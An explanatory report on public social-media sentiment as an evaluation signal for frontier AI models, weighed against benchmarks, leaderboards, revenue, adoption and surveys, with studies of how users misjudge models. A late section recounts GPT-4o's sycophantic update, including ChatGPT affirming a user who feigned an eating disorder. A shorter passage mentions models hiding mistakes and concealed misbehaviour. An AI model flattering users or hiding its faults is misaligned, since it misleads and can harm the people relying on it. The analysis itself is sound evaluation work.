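# Using public social-media sentiment as a supplementary evaluation signal for frontier AI models

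## What a social-media sentiment signal is

A social-media sentiment signal is a score for an AI model that an analyst computes from many public posts in which users say what they think of it. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People in the field call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models. Users post about them on Reddit, on smaller forums and on X (formerly Twitter), where many AI developers are active. They might say that a new version found a bug the old one missed, that a model has been lazy for the past few days, or that it costs too much. The analyst collects such posts, decides whether each author is for or against the model, and combines those decisions into a number to consider alongside test results and sales figures.

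A social-media sentiment signal is built from first-hand reports, which are people's posts about their own use of the model, as opposed to news, hearsay, jokes or advertising. The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote one in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. Litt had spent a couple of hours asking the model questions that were slightly too hard for its predecessor, o3. The improvement in mathematics seemed slight at best, and the model still made up references, but web search was much better and had just found a reference Litt had wanted for days. (Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the post in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), a collection of such reactions.) Readers can tell from the post what the task was, which model Litt compared GPT-5 with, and what happened.

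General public feeling about AI, or about an AI company, is distinct from users' experience and can be the opposite of it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) describes how quickly people in Washington decided that GPT-5 was a failure. Dave Kasten, whose acquaintances there go to him with questions about AI policy, reported that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen next. Meanwhile, use of OpenAI's models had gone up.

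Enthusiastic posts can also come from people who have not used the model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the launch post became the company's most liked ever, and the replies were mostly astonished swearing. The next day, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) found the launch a bit anticlimactic because most people could not use the model yet. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog follows new models closely, put off writing more until he had access. Very few of the many excited posts about Astra from those two days would have come from people who had used it.

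### Where the practice came from

People were reading forum comments as evidence about models before anyone proposed to count them. Part of the reason was a loss of faith in standard tests. Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in language processing, explained in May 2024 that models had often seen the test questions in their training data, and that developers under commercial pressure risked tuning their models to the tests. Researchers and practitioners, he wrote, were relying more and more on a model's "vibe", meaning how it feels to interact with it. Two months later Willison quoted the journalist Benj Edwards on "vibemarking", a half-serious name for measuring that feeling. (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues have since studied the habit, as "vibe-testing", in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026).)

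Ruder and Edwards both had organised voting in mind, but others read what users posted. In December 2023, AI News' *NeurIPS Best Papers of 2023* described itself as an early version of a service that summarises discussion in AI communities on Discord, Twitter and Reddit. Later issues carried a regular recap of LocalLlama, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the researcher Nathan Lambert described Meta's model as succinct and upbeat, and noted that LocalLlama had discussed this many times.

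With each major model release, Mowshowitz collects reactions, sorts them roughly from positive to negative and comments on them. He calls this a tradition, meant to show both the diversity of opinion and its general drift. For GPT-5 he had to cut more reactions than usual, but tried to keep the proportions of the original sample. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), about an Anthropic model, he writes that gauging reactions "requires volume and calibration" because people "draw global conclusions from local data". Some people will always call a new model terrible and others great, whatever its quality.

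Calibration here means knowing how much people normally complain about a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Mowshowitz remarked in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026) that a lot more people than usual flatly disliked it, though he thought it the best choice for most purposes. The comparison with "usual" is the informative part, but it depends on his memory of earlier threads, which nobody else can check. A sentiment signal is, more or less, an attempt to replace that memory with a written record.

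### Other ways of judging a model

Five other kinds of evidence will come up constantly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and evaluators run it the same way on every model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3.

A blind-vote leaderboard ranks models by having users choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, reads answers from two models picked by the platform, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting.

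Adoption data are counts of use, such as active users, downloads, paying firms or tokens processed (the word fragments that models read and write). Willison reported that in April 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, as an alternative to Chatbot Arena.

In a user survey, a researcher asks the same questions of a chosen group of people, including some who would never post. Their answers can still differ from what they do. In an interview that Willison (2025) quoted, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg listed what people say they want separately from their "revealed preferences".

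In-product feedback is the record of users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer. Each rating applies to one answer, but the developer holds the record and outsiders rarely see it.

People who post about a model choose the task, the timing and the wording, and nobody ensures that one poster is comparable to the next. They can therefore raise issues that no test designer thought of, but there are also many points at which their opinions can be lost or distorted before the sentiment score is calculated.

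### From one user's experience to one number

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot to reconcile two spreadsheets and gets a wrong total. She has used a product, which consists of a model, the developer's instructions to it, tools such as web search, and limits on her usage. She may not know which model answered. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that the name covered a system of models inside ChatGPT, with a router that switches to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). A few weeks later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that switching happens message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one model, with a safeguard that passes some requests to an Opus model instead.

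Settings matter about as much. Dan Shipper and Katie Parrott tested Opus 4.8 on their own programming benchmark, where it scored 63 out of 100 at extra-high effort and 42 at high effort. GPT-5.5 scored 62. So two users of Opus 4.8 could disagree about whether it beats GPT-5.5 and both be right about the setting they used. Shipper also called Opus 4.8 his favourite frontier model but kept using GPT-5.5 every day, because he much preferred OpenAI's coding application to Anthropic's desktop one. An analyst has to decide whether a score for Opus 4.8 should reflect his opinion of the model or his daily use of its rival.

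A user's view of a model depends partly on when they form it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* calls release day the worst day to review a model because too much is still unknown. Many of the first complaints about Opus 4.7 concerned temporary bugs, including a malware warning that kept appearing when it wasn't needed. One user at first found the model too literal, but after rewriting his standing instructions, he judged it better than its predecessor in every respect. If he had posted only on the first day, his opinion would have been recorded as negative.

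The user then has to decide to post, and most people never do. This can cause selection bias, which is error that arises because the people who post differ from the people who use the model. Suppose 1,000 people use a model, 800 of them satisfied and 200 not. Net sentiment, the share of positive reports minus the share of negative ones, is then +60 percentage points among users. If one in 100 satisfied users posts and one in 20 dissatisfied users does, the analyst sees 8 positive posts and 10 negative ones, for a net sentiment of −11 points. If one in 20 users in each group posts, the analyst sees 40 positive posts and 10 negative ones, and net sentiment is again +60. Losing most opinions does little harm by itself beyond making the sample smaller. Here and in the later steps, bias arises when one group's opinions are lost at a higher rate than the other's.

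Silence about a model needs the same care in interpretation. When xAI released Grok 3 in 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Go Grok Yourself* that it mostly seemed that no one cared. But the rollout was slow, and the vast majority of respondents to a poll on his Twitter account had not used the model, so they had no opinion of it to share.

When someone posts about a model, how many people see the post depends partly on the platform's recommendation system. X's system gathers candidate posts, ranks them partly by how likely each reader is to respond, and filters the result. Calm reports of ordinary work may not do well under this ranking. During the GPT-5 launch, a post by Colin Fraser, who looks for the questions that make models appear most stupid, drew 26.8 million views. Mowshowitz thought it was good that someone checks for such failures, but he also thought that finding them this way doesn't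 show that a model is stupid.

A collector now has to find her post. Searching for the model's full name will miss it if she wrote "it" or "the new one", or used an abbreviation such as "5-T" for GPT-5 Thinking. Selecting prominent accounts instead gathers posts from a different group of people. Latent Space, summarising the Astra launch in September 2026, traced the strongest praise to OpenAI staff, partners, benchmark authors and early testers. Some of them had certainly used the model, but some also had a stake in it.

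A labeller, human or automatic, then reads the post and records its stance and aspect. Stance is whether the author is for, against or neutral towards a named model, whatever the tone of the wording. Aspect is the part of the experience that the post judges, such as ability, reliability, price and limits, personality, or the company. Tone can mislead. One admirer of Opus 4.8 passed on a computational biologist's comment that the model "doesn't make me want to kill myself", which was praise. When somebody complained that GPT-5 was rude, another user joked, "Holy shit it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI on a par with people). Some posts are unclear even to a practised reader. The economist Robin Hanson reported that GPT-5 kept inventing objections to unusual policies and then backing down, which made it seem more human, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether Hanson meant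 this as a compliment. To measure how often an automatic labeller is wrong, analysts compare its labels with those in a reference set, a batch of posts that several people have labelled.

The last step is to choose a formula. In a hypothetical set of 50 positive, 30 negative and 20 neutral reports, net sentiment is +20 if the analyst keeps the neutral reports in the total and +25 if the analyst drops them. If the bookkeeper complained three times in one evening, the analyst must also decide whether to count her once or three times. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but a score means little unless the analyst states them.

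Even then, a single score is hard to interpret because, as Mowshowitz notes, some people always complain. Analysts therefore compare sentiment across a release window, which covers equal periods before and after a model's launch. They can also test the signal against a loss of quality that the developer later confirmed and dated, by checking whether the score fell when the model got worse.

### Five posts about one model

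The five posts below are invented, and so are the model, Larch 2, and its maker, Larch Labs.

1. "Larch 2 is out and the demo is unreal. Larch Labs has won."
2. "Gave Larch 2 the invoice parser I've been stuck on since Monday. Found the bug in a minute. Okay then."
3. "Everyone at work says Larch 2 got dumber this week."
4. "Oh great, Larch 2 turned my thesis chapter into bullet points again. Love that for me."
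5. "Larch 2 halved the time I spend on reports! Sign up with my code for 20% off."

Only the posts about the invoice parser and the thesis chapter are first-hand reports of the model's quality. The person who admires the demo has watched a presentation and is cheering for a company. The remark about everyone at work is hearsay. It might be true, but the colleagues might also post about it themselves, and counting the remark would then count them twice. The post with the discount code is advertising because its writer gains from making the claim, though they may well use Larch 2 and may well have saved the time they describe.

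A program that judged posts by tone alone would probably count the thesis post as praise because it contains "great" and "love". It would then have four posts in favour and one against, for a net sentiment of +60. Counting only the two first-hand reports, and reading them correctly, gives one in favour and one against, for a net sentiment of zero.

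## What benchmarks, revenue and adoption show, and what user opinion can add

Reading thousands of posts a week about a model takes staff, software and upkeep, so an analyst should first decide whether the result would add anything to the existing evidence. The table compares public opinion with the five alternatives. Its last column gives a rough judgement of how much a developer or its fans would have to spend to raise each figure without improving the model.

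| Evidence | What it measures | Who counts | How fast it moves | What else moves it | What faking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Success on fixed tasks | No users, only the tasks' authors | Days after release | Settings, tools, leaked questions | Little for a developer, if the questions are public |
| Blind-vote leaderboards | Which of two answers a visitor prefers | Visitors who choose to vote | Days to weeks | Length and style of answers | Little to moderate |
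| Revenue | What customers pay | Buyers, in proportion to spending | Months | Price, contracts, bundles | A great deal, since false accounts are fraud |
| Adoption data | How many people use a model, or how much | Users, accounts or tokens | Days to months | Defaults, free offers, long answers | Moderate: giveaways, automated traffic |
| User surveys | Answers to set questions | People the pollster reaches | Days for a standing panel, months for a single study | Wording, awareness of the brand | A lot for a closed panel, almost nothing for an open poll |
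| Public opinion | Stance in first-hand reports | People who post where the analyst looks | Hours | News, fashion, product faults | Little, above all on a small forum |

### Benchmarks and blind votes

Anyone who doubts a benchmark score can rerun the benchmark, which isn't possible with social-media posts. A benchmark may also be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a new version of a model fixes more bugs than the old one.

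The trouble lies in the fixed tasks. Ruder's worry was that models had already seen many of the questions in training, and the effect of that can be large. In an invented case, a model solves 60% of questions it has never seen, and a fifth of the test is in its training data. If it has memorised that fifth, it scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%. The eight extra points exceed the 4.9 that separated Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. (That is no evidence that Opus's gain came from leakage, only that leakage could produce a gain of that size.)

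Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores rise. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. Once all the leading models score near the top of a test, luck and mistakes in the answer key account for much of the remaining difference between them.

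Blind-vote leaderboards avoid the fixed tasks of benchmarks because each voter brings a prompt, and hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. But each vote covers only one short exchange. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), this leaves out price, interface, content policy and reliability over long use. For example, a voter choosing between two answers does not learn that one of the models reaches its message limit by mid-morning. Developers can also game these leaderboards.

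### When a model feels different from its scores

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. 82% had tested models informally, by trying their own prompts and judging the answers, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judge an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. The volunteers were very different from the general public, since 94% were AI specialists or other technical people and 92% used AI every day, but they were quite similar to the people whose posts a sentiment signal collects.

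The researchers' experiment shows how these users could be right about the models, though they could also be wrong. It used 100 short programming problems from each of two standard benchmarks, and four invented users, ranging from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have put it. Two models answered, and a panel of language models judged which answer the user would prefer. A correct program beat an incorrect one. If both were correct, or neither was, the judges compared qualities such as clarity, tone and mental effort, weighted by how much that user cared about each. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on one of the benchmarks.

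| Invented user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Prompts rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the original prompts, changing only the user's criteria takes GPT-5.1 from losing nearly every contest to winning nine in ten. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while the smaller model wrote long, tutor-like answers. Rewriting the prompts for the beginner raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording changed very little, so the effect does not come from rewording alone.

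The effect of the criteria is better supported than the effect of the rewriting. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons between other pairs of models. They agreed with the automatic judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the few rewritten prompts, and the researchers call that part inconclusive. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts, and it and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges of their own contests, although the trends were mostly similar when a different model did the rewriting. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of models. The larger of two Qwen models won 54% of the beginner's contests with or without rewriting.

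Even the better-supported half alone makes "which model is better?" an incomplete question, because the answer depends on whose tasks count and what those people want from a model's response. A benchmark designer settles this by choosing the tasks, while an analyst of public opinion has to work with whatever mix of tasks the posters had, usually without knowing what it was.

### Revenue

Revenue is useful evidence because it reflects what people paid for, but the person who pays for a model is often not the person who uses it. *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Sellers, 2026) describes how the insurance broker HUB International rolled out Claude to its whole workforce of more than 20,000. Because this was a single decision by management, Anthropic's income from the deal might not change until the contract came up for renewal, even if half the staff came to dislike the model.

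Bundling also makes adoption and revenue harder to interpret. Sellers cites a survey of US insurance carriers, published in May 2026, in which about nine in ten carriers had OpenAI's technology, often because it came inside Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's was present at 55%, usually as a second model beside OpenAI's. Microsoft advertises one Copilot tier at $30 per seat, but the required Microsoft 365 subscription brings the cost to about $42.50, and it is unclear how much of that reflects buyers' opinion of the language model.

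A price rise can increase revenue while lowering users' opinion of a product. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $20 a month, the developer raises the price to $25, and ten of them cancel in protest. Monthly revenue still rises from $2,000 to $2,250. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, only 43.5% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan after a 25% price rise. People threaten to cancel more often than they actually cancel, so that figure is probably a better measure of annoyance than of future revenue.

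### Adoption

Adoption data move faster than revenue and include people who pay nothing, but they depend heavily on which assistants are already installed. TV Technology's *Comscore's New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026) gives Comscore's count of desktop visitors for March 2026: 87 million for ChatGPT, 44 million for Copilot and 30 million for Gemini. But Gemini was ahead of Copilot in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), a February survey in which 24% of US adults said they ever use Gemini and 17% said so of Copilot. Copilot comes with the software on office computers, which raises its desktop count but reveals little about whether it gives better answers.

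Growth rates are hard to interpret without absolute numbers. Comscore reported that Claude's desktop conversations had risen 1,858% since October 2025, to 22 million, compared with 244 million for ChatGPT. Epoch AI, which surveys a randomly chosen panel, estimated that 3.0% of US adults used Claude weekly in early March 2026 and 4.3% in early April (90% interval 3.4% to 5.4%). A product can also lose market share and still have many users. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users.

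Ranking models by tokens used can give the opposite order from ranking them by number of users. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chat model ten questions a day, at 1,000 tokens a question, while 50 programmers each use a million tokens a day running another model as a coding agent. The coding model uses 50 million tokens a day, five times the chat model's 10 million, with one-twentieth as many users.

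Some models are also wordier than others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, had crowd workers chat with one of six models. DeepSeek-R1, which displays its reasoning, produced about 390 words per round of conversation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 150. If both models had the same number of users and rounds of conversation, DeepSeek-R1 would lead a ranking by words by 2.6 to 1. In a post on X, reproduced in Backlist's *we've added unique user rankings*, the operator of a usage ranking gave this as the reason for adding a count of unique users: "some models are token heavy so they skew upwards".

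Unique users are the better measure of how many people chose a model, but someone who tried it once and hated it counts as much as someone who works with it all day.

### What surveys add, and where they disagree

A pollster can reach people who never post and ask every respondent the same question. The polling firm YouGov did this in the United States from February to July 2026, and different products came first depending on the question. YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) covers adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days. Respondents first chose the tools they would consider using, then the one they liked or preferred using most. ChatGPT came first with 33.7%, Gemini second with 18.2%, and Claude fifth with 6.1%. Sellers reports that Claude led on satisfaction, with a net score of 59.3 to ChatGPT's 53.5. The satisfaction score is a net figure, like net sentiment, and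 covers only a tool's current and former users.

Few people can prefer a product that few have tried, but those who use it can still be very happy with it. YouGov's question about accuracy shows how much the result depends on who is counted. Among all AI users, Claude's net score for accuracy was 14.4 and ChatGPT's was 30.3, but only 59.3% of those users had heard of Claude, against 94.3% for ChatGPT. Dividing each score by the share who knew the brand gives 24.3 and 32.1, which halves the gap. Net sentiment resembles satisfaction more than preference, and it need not follow market share, because having many users does not in itself raise a model's score.

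Claude's lead on satisfaction also comes more from former users than from current ones. Among current users, DeepSeek scored 76.4, Claude 76.0 and ChatGPT 72.5. Among former users, Claude scored 30.4 and ChatGPT −2.8. YouGov's samples held more than 530 current and former users. With 530, a net score near 59 has a margin of error of up to about seven points, so the American figures alone don't establish Claude's 5.8-point lead. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* gives British scores of 56.2 for Claude, 46.5 for Gemini and 46.0 for ChatGPT, which make the lead more believable.

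Another survey found a different winner. *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026) reports results from the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which questioned 2,711 people in March 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini scored 76, Copilot 74, and Claude and ChatGPT 73 each. Copilot's second place is especially hard to reconcile with YouGov's British table, where it scored 37.2, below Amazon's Alexa. The two organisations used different scales, periods and respondents, and the published figures do not show which difference matters most. An analyst who checks a sentiment signal against a satisfaction survey will have to choose which survey to use, and should do so before seeing the score.

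Who answers a survey can affect the result more than the products themselves do. In Pew's survey, about seven times as many American adults had ever used ChatGPT (44%) as had ever used Claude (6%). Two months later, the AI newsletter The Neuron asked its readers which tool they used most, and Claude beat ChatGPT two to one, as Harvey (2026) reports in *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here's Why)*. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large reversal. Newsletter readers who choose to vote are not typical of American adults, and people who post about models on Reddit are probably more like those readers than like the adults Pew surveyed.

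Awan and colleagues deliberately surveyed roughly that group, recruiting mainly through Reddit forums on AI and productivity in late 2025. They got 388 responses covering seven platforms. A quarter of the respondents to the main wave had used Claude in the past six months. The main result was a near tie on a five-point scale, with Claude at 3.80 and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both at 3.78. The samples are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the gap in perceived quality has really narrowed. The comparisons between platforms use the 237 responses from the second wave, in which only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek. The difference between Claude and ChatGPT is 0.02 points, give or take about 0.35, so they could be tied or either could have a modest lead.

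Two models can tie overall even when users prefer each for different tasks. Users rated Claude 4.00 and ChatGPT 3.65 for technical tasks, but 3.14 and 3.46 respectively for creating content. In an average of only these two ratings, Claude would lead if technical tasks made up more than about 48% of the total, and ChatGPT would lead below that. The ratings are shaky (the technical gap was not statistically significant), but the same arithmetic applies to any two models with different strengths. On these ratings, a programmers' forum would favour Claude and a copywriters' forum would favour ChatGPT, even if every poster reported their experience accurately.

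Ratings also varied with the first AI chat tool people had used. The 100 people who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, and the 39 who started with something else rated it 2.82. The researchers suggest that people anchor on the first tool they use. Another possibility is that those who started elsewhere had different needs, which a survey of this kind can't rule out. If the two groups had been equal in size, ChatGPT's average would have been 3.49 instead of 3.78, slightly below Gemini's 3.51, with no change in either product.

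How researchers collect an opinion also affects it. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, crowd workers chatted for 10 to 15 minutes without knowing which model they were using. CLUE, a language model, then interviewed them about the experience and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 1,206 of 1,989 sessions, and the ratings averaged 4.58. Another language model scored the same people's comments from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and their general opinion averaged 1.97, or mediocre.

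The order of the models also changed. Meta's Llama had the highest explicit rating, 4.71, but its 1.80 for general opinion was second from the bottom. Crowd workers depend on good reviews from the people who hire them, so they may rate generously. An interviewer who keeps asking for improvements may also draw out complaints that users don't feel strongly about. Posts resemble the interview more than the rating, so a lukewarm average from posts doesn't by itself mean that users are unhappy. But the interviews add detail that the ratings lack. Users split sharply over whether they wanted to see DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and they thought the models were better at understanding a request (2.60) than at meeting it (2.29).

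### How much opinion there is in public posts

Many online discussions of a model express no opinion of it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to download. Only 18 threads expressed liking and 17 disliking. The rest were neutral, and many were requests for help. The most common topic was permission to download a model, with 85 mentions, mostly about Meta's Llama family, which requires an application. In another 47 threads, people asked for a reference number so they could cite a model. Output quality came up 53 times, but 31 of those mentions concerned one image-editing model that a community member maintains.

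At that rate of about 5%, an analyst would have to read about 7,500 threads to find 400 with a clear stance. Liu, Yu and colleagues had 3,630 usable threads for all 38 models. Those threads can't support a score, but they are still useful for finding out what problems people run into, which was the purpose of the study.

Counting mentions does not measure opinion. *Claude US Online Discourse Initial Deep Dive* (2026), a report on American online discussion of Claude, warns that naming a brand in a post "does not establish stance", since the writer may be praising, criticising, comparing or quoting. Attention also does not reliably lead to use. Morning Consult, another polling firm, found that awareness of xAI's Grok had risen by 7.5 percentage points, to about 38%, while active use rose by 1.5 points.

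### The case for and against relying on opinion

The best reason to use user opinion is that it covers work for which nobody has written a test. In Itzhak and colleagues' survey, one of the most common ways to test a model was to try it on tasks from one's own work. When Awan and colleagues asked users to name their worst frustration, 8.8% of the answers concerned usage limits and 8.2% slow responses. A model could have severe problems with both and still keep its score on SWE-bench Pro. Users have also sometimes noticed faults before the developer's tests detected them.

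Social-media posts are also available sooner than survey results, often within hours of a launch, and many name the model version. YouGov questions people daily, but its American satisfaction table pools six months of answers. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and then Fable 5 in those months, so "Claude" in the table refers to several models. Posts also take little effort to collect because people have already written them. In contrast, Awan and colleagues got complete answers from only 180 of their 388 respondents, and Liu, Wang and colleagues had to discard two in five sessions.

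However, the analyst doesn't know who the posters are or what they were doing. The gap between Pew's adults and The Neuron's readers suggests how far a sentiment score could be from the opinion of all users. Collecting more posts from the same people would make the score more precise without correcting this bias. Tracking changes in sentiment within one community, rather than its absolute level, reduces the problem, because a programmers' forum in May is at least roughly comparable with the same forum in April. Some of the problem remains because a launch attracts newcomers, and ChatGPT's averages show that a change in the mix of users can shift the result.

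User opinion reveals little about whether a model is safe. Someone who uses a model to reconcile two spreadsheets will never learn whether it could help make a weapon, and someone who does learn this has every reason to keep quiet. Users also can't complain about mistakes that a model hides from them. Sentiment may even improve when a model becomes less safe. Among the frustrations that Awan and colleagues collected, 15.3% were about censorship, mostly refusals and blocked creative work, while 2.9% were about models that agree with the user instead of correcting them. A developer who removed a filter that stops dangerous requests might therefore see the sentiment score go up. Evaluators need tests designed to find dangerous abilities and concealed misbehaviour, even when sentiment is rising.

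## How accurately users judge the models they use

If users misjudge models mostly in the same direction, an analyst who samples and labels their posts perfectly will still get a wrong score. So it matters how reliable even a sincere first-hand report is.

### Whether AI saved them time

Users' judgements about speed are a good test because speed can be measured. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

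The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers were fairly good at judging time in general, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times, which they recorded themselves, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Nobody did the same task twice, so each programmer had to compare the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken under the other condition. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort, which they may have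 mistaken for less time, but Becker and colleagues could not establish that this explains the result.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks the true gain is larger, because some of the keenest AI users declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. So a programmer who posted in early 2026 that AI made them faster was probably right about the direction of the effect.

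The size of the gain is more doubtful. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff, who probably had the earlier trial in mind, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. When METR (2025) announced that trial, it already considered people's poor estimates of speedup a more robust lesson than the slowdown.

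METR's two trials compared working with AI to working without it, so neither shows how well people compare two models. But a user who posts "this saved me three hours" is making the same comparison that the programmers got wrong, while one who posts "it found the bug in a minute" is only describing what happened.

### What they expected to see

Most people have read something about a model before they try it, and this affects their opinion afterwards. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a description of a randomly chosen model, so some people with GPT-3.5 read that they had GPT-5. Before starting, people whose description overstated their model's abilities rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those whose description understated them rated it at 4.79. After three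 tasks, the gap was smaller but still there.

The quality of people's work depended on the real model, not on the description. Changes in their opinion were strongly linked to whether the model had met expectations, but had no detectable link to the quality of their work.

That last contrast is somewhat uncertain, for two reasons. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who also agreed only weakly with one another. Noise in the grades makes any link to quality harder to detect. The question "did it meet your expectations?" is also close to "what do you think of it now?" The evidence for the description's effect is stronger because Morabito and colleagues assigned descriptions at random.

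Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar effect when people chose a model for themselves. One model had five stars for performance, and the other had three stars but a better energy label. Both were really GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the greener model reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality than the 105 who chose the other. Because people weren't randomly assigned a model, those who chose the greener one may have been harsher raters to begin with.

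Labels can also bias readers against AI. Readers in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared literary passages by people and by AI. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5% when it was labeled as human-written.

People may expect AI to help them even after reading that it makes performance worse. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, falsely told 64 people that an AI system would adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task to suit them. About half read that the system improved performance, and the rest that it worsened performance and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with it, and still thought afterwards that it had helped. They did do slightly better when they believed it was on, so the belief may have been partly self-fulfilling. In the earlier word-puzzle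 experiments of *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI was choosing puzzles to suit them also rated their own performance higher, but what they were told about the system had no significant effect on errors.

Collecting more posts does not remove this kind of error, because everyone has seen the same launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deserves 6 out of 10, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and an impressive launch adds 1 point to every rating. The average of 400 posts then has a random error of about 0.1 points (2 divided by the square root of 400), but it is still about 1 point too high. A launch that raises expectations too far can also lead to disappointment later. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people given an overly flattering description of the model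 lowered their opinion of it as they worked, although the model stayed the same.

### When users liked a fault

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to users' own ratings. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals and trains the model to give answers that score higher. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

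The new version did well on the standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers'.

The update reached everyone on 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT was flattering people excessively and even supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". It was also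 watching its own usage data, so public complaints may not have been the deciding factor in restoring the old version.

Someone who receives a compliment from a chatbot can't easily tell that everyone else is getting one too. People can judge this much more easily if they read other users' screenshots or test the chatbot with a trick prompt like the hunger prompt. An analyst who counted only happy and unhappy users would have repeated OpenAI's mistake if most users were happy. The complaints described the fault, even if few people made them.

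### The launch of GPT-5

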